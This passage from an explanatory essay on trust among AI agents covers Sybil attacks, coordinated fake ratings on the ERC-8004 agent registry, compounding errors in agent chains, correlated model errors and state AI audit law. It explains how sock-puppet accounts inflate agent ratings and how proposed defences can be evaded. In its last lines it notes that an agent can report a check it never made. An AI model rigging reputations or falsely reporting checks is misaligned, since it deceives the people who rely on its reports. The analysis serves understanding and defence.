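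In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once. It can use them to praise its own agent, attack a competitor or crowd out newcomers. EigenTrust, for example, reserves some downloads for newcomers. If an attacker controls 990 of the 1,000 newcomers, it will receive about 99% of those downloads. Each of its identities can supply one fake file and disappear, and the ten honest newcomers will rarely get a chance to prove themselves.

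Kamvar and colleagues propose making each new member solve a puzzle that a computer cannot, such as reading distorted text. This doesn't work in a network of AI agents, because the legitimate members are computers too. Fees and deposits still work, since an attacker has to pay for every identity and an honest agent needs only one. But they must exceed what a false identity can earn.

### What happened on a public registry

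ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared records that anyone can read and that are hard to alter. It defines three registries, for agents' identities, ratings and independent checks of their work. An agent could consult them before dealing with an unfamiliar agent, without relying on a company to run the system.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, along with the files these records link to, the cost of each entry and related payments. The registry of independent checks was not yet in operation.

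| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
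| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% did not link to a file that described the agent. The paper's abstract calls the services in the second row "live", but its method counts any service that an agent's file declares, so the share that worked may be lower.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis by OB-David of Ethereum data up to 9 June, found that about 95% of agents had no recorded clients and that agents rarely rated one another. As one reader replied, agents may deal with each other without leaving a trace on the blockchain, so the registry can be a poor guide to how much they trade. But a buyer who consults it still finds no record of clients for most agents.

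The ratings had four weaknesses as a basis for trust. First, reviewers used the same field for different scales and measures. Some rated agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. Still others recorded revenue in dollars, so an average could mix a satisfaction score of 4 with earnings of $1,600.

A single reviewer could also move an agent's average to any level, because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced the average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would not solve this. If an agent has four ratings that average 85, two ratings of 100 would raise its average to 90. Counting only ratings that appeared to use a scale of 100, the median agent with an average below 90 needed one additional rating of 100 to reach 90.

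Almost none of the ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of them, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, Xiong and colleagues looked for the type of digital-dollar transfer that agents' payment software uses and found that 93.8% of reviewers had never made one. Some of these reviewers may have used a free service or paid in another way.

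Finally, a false rating cost only about a quarter of a cent on Base. The median agent there with identifiable income had received $0.70, which Xiong and colleagues note is 259 times the cost of a rating. They did not test whether better ratings brought agents more business, so the comparison does not show that manipulation was profitable.

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can evade this rule by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues looked for coordination by tracing where each reviewer's account got its first funds and flagging accounts that shared a source. A shared source is only suggestive evidence of coordination, because unrelated people could receive their first funds from the same exchange.

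Some cases are harder to explain innocently. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then made no further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts funded from the same source wrote about three-quarters of all ratings. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so flagged ratings did not always help the agents that received them.

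ERC-8004's designers did not intend the plain average of ratings as a trust score. In the specification, they warn about Sybil attacks, tell users to choose whose ratings to count, and expect outside services to calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services needed to judge reviewers do not yet exist, and that any service would have to use the same unsupported ratings.

They recommend several changes, which they have not built or tested. Fixed scales would make ratings comparable. Using the median instead of the average would stop one extreme rating from deciding the score. However, an agent with ten honest ratings could still control its median by adding eleven false ones, which would cost about three cents on Base.

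Requiring proof of payment would add only fees to the cost of a false rating, because an owner can pay his own agent from another account and get the money back. Counting all accounts with the same source of funds as one reviewer would defeat the 80 accounts on Base, until their operator learned to fund them separately. It could also count unrelated, honest reviewers as one because they use the same exchange.

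Xiong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they would lose if a rating proved false. A deposit large enough to deter a fraudster may also deter an honest buyer, who gains little from writing a review.

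## How trust passes along chains of people and agents

A buyer who checks a seller's reputation score relies on the reviewers as well as the seller. Many tasks that people give to AI agents involve longer chains, in which a person depends on an agent that depends on other agents. The person usually sees only the first agent.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a dairy manager asks her AI assistant to find a replacement pump that can move cream at 80 °C and arrive by Friday. The assistant passes the job to another company's purchasing agent, which searches a supplier's online stock service. The answer comes back to the manager through the purchasing agent and then the assistant.

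| Who relies on whom | What the relying party can check | Information lost on the way out | Information lost on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager on assistant | The assistant's restatement of her request, and the pump's name and price | The old pump clogged, which she forgot to mention | Nobody has confirmed the delivery date |
| Assistant on purchasing agent | Whether the answer names a real pump with a rating above 80 °C | The liquid is cream, because the assistant asks for a "food-grade pump, 80 °C" | The agent compared only two pumps |
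| Purchasing agent on stock service | The supplier's published specifications and other suppliers' prices | The Friday deadline, because the search form has no field for it | The temperature rating applies to water, and the stock count dates from last night |

The manager reads that the assistant has found a suitable pump and that it will arrive by Friday. Nobody has lied to her, and each party did roughly what the previous one asked. But cream is thicker than water, so the new pump may clog too, and the supplier may have sold the last one this morning.

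Those who receive a request also rely on whoever sent it. The supplier relies on the purchasing agent to have authority to buy, and the purchasing agent relies on the assistant to describe what the manager needs. Each message can disclose more than the task requires, as happened in Xu and colleagues' experiments with agents that held secrets.

### Why trust is not transitive

Trust is not transitive. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl, but if Ann trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carl, it doesn't follow that Ann trusts Carl. A patient may trust her surgeon to remove her appendix, and the surgeon may trust his accountant, but his skill in surgery is little evidence that he can judge accountants.

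The same gap exists between an agent's own work and its choice of other agents. Suppose half of all suppliers are careful and send the right pump 95% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. If the purchasing agent can't tell them apart, the chance of getting the right pump is:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.78

If the agent picks a careful supplier 80% of the time, the chance rises to 88%. It may fill in every order form perfectly in either case, so its record on order forms does not show which figure applies. In the EigenTrust simulations, colluders exploited this gap by vouching for suppliers of fake files.

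The purchasing agent may also trust a supplier for reasons the manager doesn't share. If it favours a supplier because the supplier always pays the agent's operator its commission on time, that trust is well-founded, but she can't use it to judge the supplier's pumps.

People may extend trust along a chain even to links they cannot judge. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves in which trust spread across the stages of a task when users could evaluate only some of them. A manager who has seen her AI assistant summarise documents well may therefore trust it to choose a purchasing agent, though she has never been able to judge how well it does that.

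### How errors build up

Suppose a request passes through five steps, each of which goes right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, nobody catches them and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of success is:

0.95⁵ = 0.77

Almost one order in four fails, even though each party is 95% reliable. For 95% of orders to succeed, each party would have to be about 99% reliable.

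If a check after each step catches and corrects 60% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2%:

0.98⁵ = 0.90

This assumes that the checks never reject correct work. Five checks also take more effort than one, and a single check at the end that caught 60% of failed orders would raise the success rate to 91%, slightly more than the five separate checks. But earlier checks can use details that later messages leave out. The manager sees only a short summary, which doesn't mention that the temperature rating applies to water. If she could catch only 20% of failed orders, the success rate would be 82%.

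Errors in a chain do less damage when they occur together. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time, the chain works 77% of the time when their errors are independent, but 95% of the time when all five fail on the same unusual orders. When several agents do the same job so that they can correct one another, errors that occur together do more damage.

### Whether several models are better than one

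Suppose three agents each choose the right pump 90% of the time, and the dairy buys whichever pump a majority chooses. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.97

If the three agents always err together, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as one agent alone. If they err together on half of the orders and independently on the other half, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

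The result also depends on whether the agents that are wrong give the same answer. If two agents choose the same wrong pump, they outvote the agent that was right, but if they choose different wrong pumps, no pump has a majority and the dairy can ask a person to decide.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice answers and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often in these cases, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong,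 although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Shared errors weaken a model's ability to check another model. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

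In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Any sensible firm might have rejected some of these applicants, so the gap may overstate the effect of shared mistakes.

Random choice is also a low baseline for the multiple-choice questions, because some wrong answers look plausible to anyone who half knows the subject. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair's shared failures on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

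They also used file compression to compare how the models wrote, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than two with different patterns. After they adjusted for how often each character appeared, shared failure averaged 0.17 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 among those with the least similar. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared about as many failures as those whose answers differed least, so a company can't assume that two models will make different mistakes just because they give different answers to open-ended questions. The link between similar writing and shared failure was modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether groups of dissimilar models make better decisions.

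Overlap can be much larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

Three human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range the paper cites for people, would be worth 2.1 independent ones. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research, and because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

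*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found less agreement between models on calculations. Across 500 problems, the correlations between five models' answer patterns ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. This measure covers all the answers, not just the errors, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

A second model's opinion therefore adds some evidence, but less than the calculation for independent agents implies, and how much less depends on the task. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found more overlap among them. A different kind of check may help more than another model. For example, the dairy could ask the manufacturer for test results with cream.

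### When an AI corrects a human expert

Chains can also contain a human expert who uses an AI on a client's behalf. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues tested how clients respond when they see the AI correct the expert. In a simulated online conversation, 157 participants played students choosing courses with the help of a human adviser. The adviser worked alone, consulted an AI when he chose to, or had an AI that monitored the conversation automatically.

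In half of the versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser did not notice at first. Either the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book or the AI found it. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and none could check it independently.

Participants rated their trust in the adviser from 1 to 100. When he worked alone, the average was 84.6 without a mistake and 63.9 with one. When he consulted the AI, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. With a mistake, willingness to use him again, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 6.4 to 4.4 when he worked alone, from 6.1 to 4.9 when he consulted the AI, and from 5.9 to 5.3 when the AI monitored him automatically.

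People who had watched the AI catch a mistake did not trust it significantly more than people who had seen it when there was nothing to correct. Trust in the adviser fell less in the groups with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit to the adviser.

One explanation is that a mistake shows that an adviser can fail, while a client who already expects software to catch invalid courses learns little when it catches one. Participants also had little basis for judging the AI, because it was always right when it intervened and didn't indicate how confident it was. An AI that sometimes raised false alarms might have produced different results.

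Whether the clients judged the adviser fairly depends on what they would rely on him to do. If he always works with the AI, his clients will get valid schedules, and refusing to return would be under-trust. But if he might work without it next time, it makes sense for them to remember the mistake. Either way, an adviser who lets clients see the AI correct him may lose their trust, which gives him a reason to hide the correction.

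The clients' focus on the adviser fits Shen's (2022) argument in *Trust in AI*. Shen treats an AI as a tool without moral agency, so trusting it means expecting it to behave in a certain way. But when somebody else deploys the AI, that person's values and incentives may conflict with the user's. Shen calls this "human-AI-human trust" and splits it into three problems, two about trusting an AI and one about trusting a person.

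In the advising office, the adviser and the student both have to judge whether the AI catches invalid courses, but the student has less evidence. She also has to trust the adviser to use it properly and in her interest. Even an AI that caught every invalid course would not help her if he ignored its warnings, or if the college had set it to recommend courses with empty seats. Benevolence and integrity therefore matter in the people who deploy the software, even if the terms don't apply to the software itself.

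Shen also argues that people can judge a model without understanding its inner workings, as long as they can run it on inputs they choose. The dairy's manager can test her assistant this way, but not the purchasing agent behind it. The company that runs that agent may also change the agent's instructions between orders, so she has to rely on other people's evidence about how it behaves.

### What an audit can vouch for

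A user who can't test a system can trust its developer to keep it working as promised. Tielman and colleagues point out that when people trust an AI to keep a "contract", in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, the obligation falls on the developer. If the user doubts the developer, she can trust an auditor to examine the company and a regulator to punish it for breaking the rules. Each of them replaces a technical question she can't answer with a question about people, such as whether the auditor is competent and has any reason to lie, but also adds a link to the chain of trust.

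Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California and New York have similar laws but do not require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

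The Act's rules are meant to make the auditor trustworthy. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts and unredacted documents. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

The audit covers the developer's compliance with the Act, which mainly requires the developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The developer writes the plan and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, therefore describes the audits as confirming compliance with companies' "own standards". A favourable report is evidence that a company did what it promised, but not that its promises were adequate.

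The dairy's manager also couldn't learn from a favourable report how often a model recommends the wrong pump. The Act's catastrophic risks are incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements where the company has broken the rules, so a report could reveal poor management. But the report covers past conduct, and the company may release new models before the next audit.

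Information is lost in this chain too. The developer publishes a summary and a copy of the report, but may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety. It must describe and justify what it removes. The state also receives a redacted copy, so readers have to trust the auditor's conclusions where the evidence has been removed. Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that amount.

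At the start of December 2026, the Act was law, but its first provisions were not due to apply until 1 January 2027. Congress could still override the audit requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand.

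*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that also calls for external audits, but *With new Democratic Congress incoming* (CBS News, 2026) describes it as voluntary and nonbinding.

### When everyone assumes someone else has checked

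A result can go unchecked even when many people and agents in the chain could check it. The dairy's manager may assume the purchasing agent has confirmed that the pump suits cream. The company that runs the purchasing agent may expect the supplier to warn of any problem, while the supplier's terms of sale leave the buyer to judge whether the pump is suitable. An auditor may have approved the assistant's developer without examining any purchases.

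Adding a checker can even make matters worse. If one careful person catches 60% of errors, two who work equally carefully and independently catch 84%:

1 − 0.4² = 0.84

But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%:

1 − 0.7² = 0.51

One careful person checking alone would have caught more, and people who would bear little of the loss have even less reason to check carefully.

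People may also blame someone who could not have prevented the error. If the pump clogs, the manager's colleagues may hold her responsible because she placed the order, although she knew the least about the pump. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues believe their participants similarly held the adviser responsible, but they inferred this from trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility directly. The Illinois Act doesn't let people who are harmed sue under it, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

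A company can reduce the confusion by assigning each check to a particular party and requiring agents to pass on the results. If the manager read "temperature rating confirmed for water, suitability for cream not checked", she would know what to ask the supplier. The Illinois audits apply a similar principle within companies, because the auditor has to assess whether the developer has made senior staff responsible for its internal controls and given them enough authority. But an agent can report a check it never made, so it should also pass on the evidence, such as the page of the specification that gives the rating.
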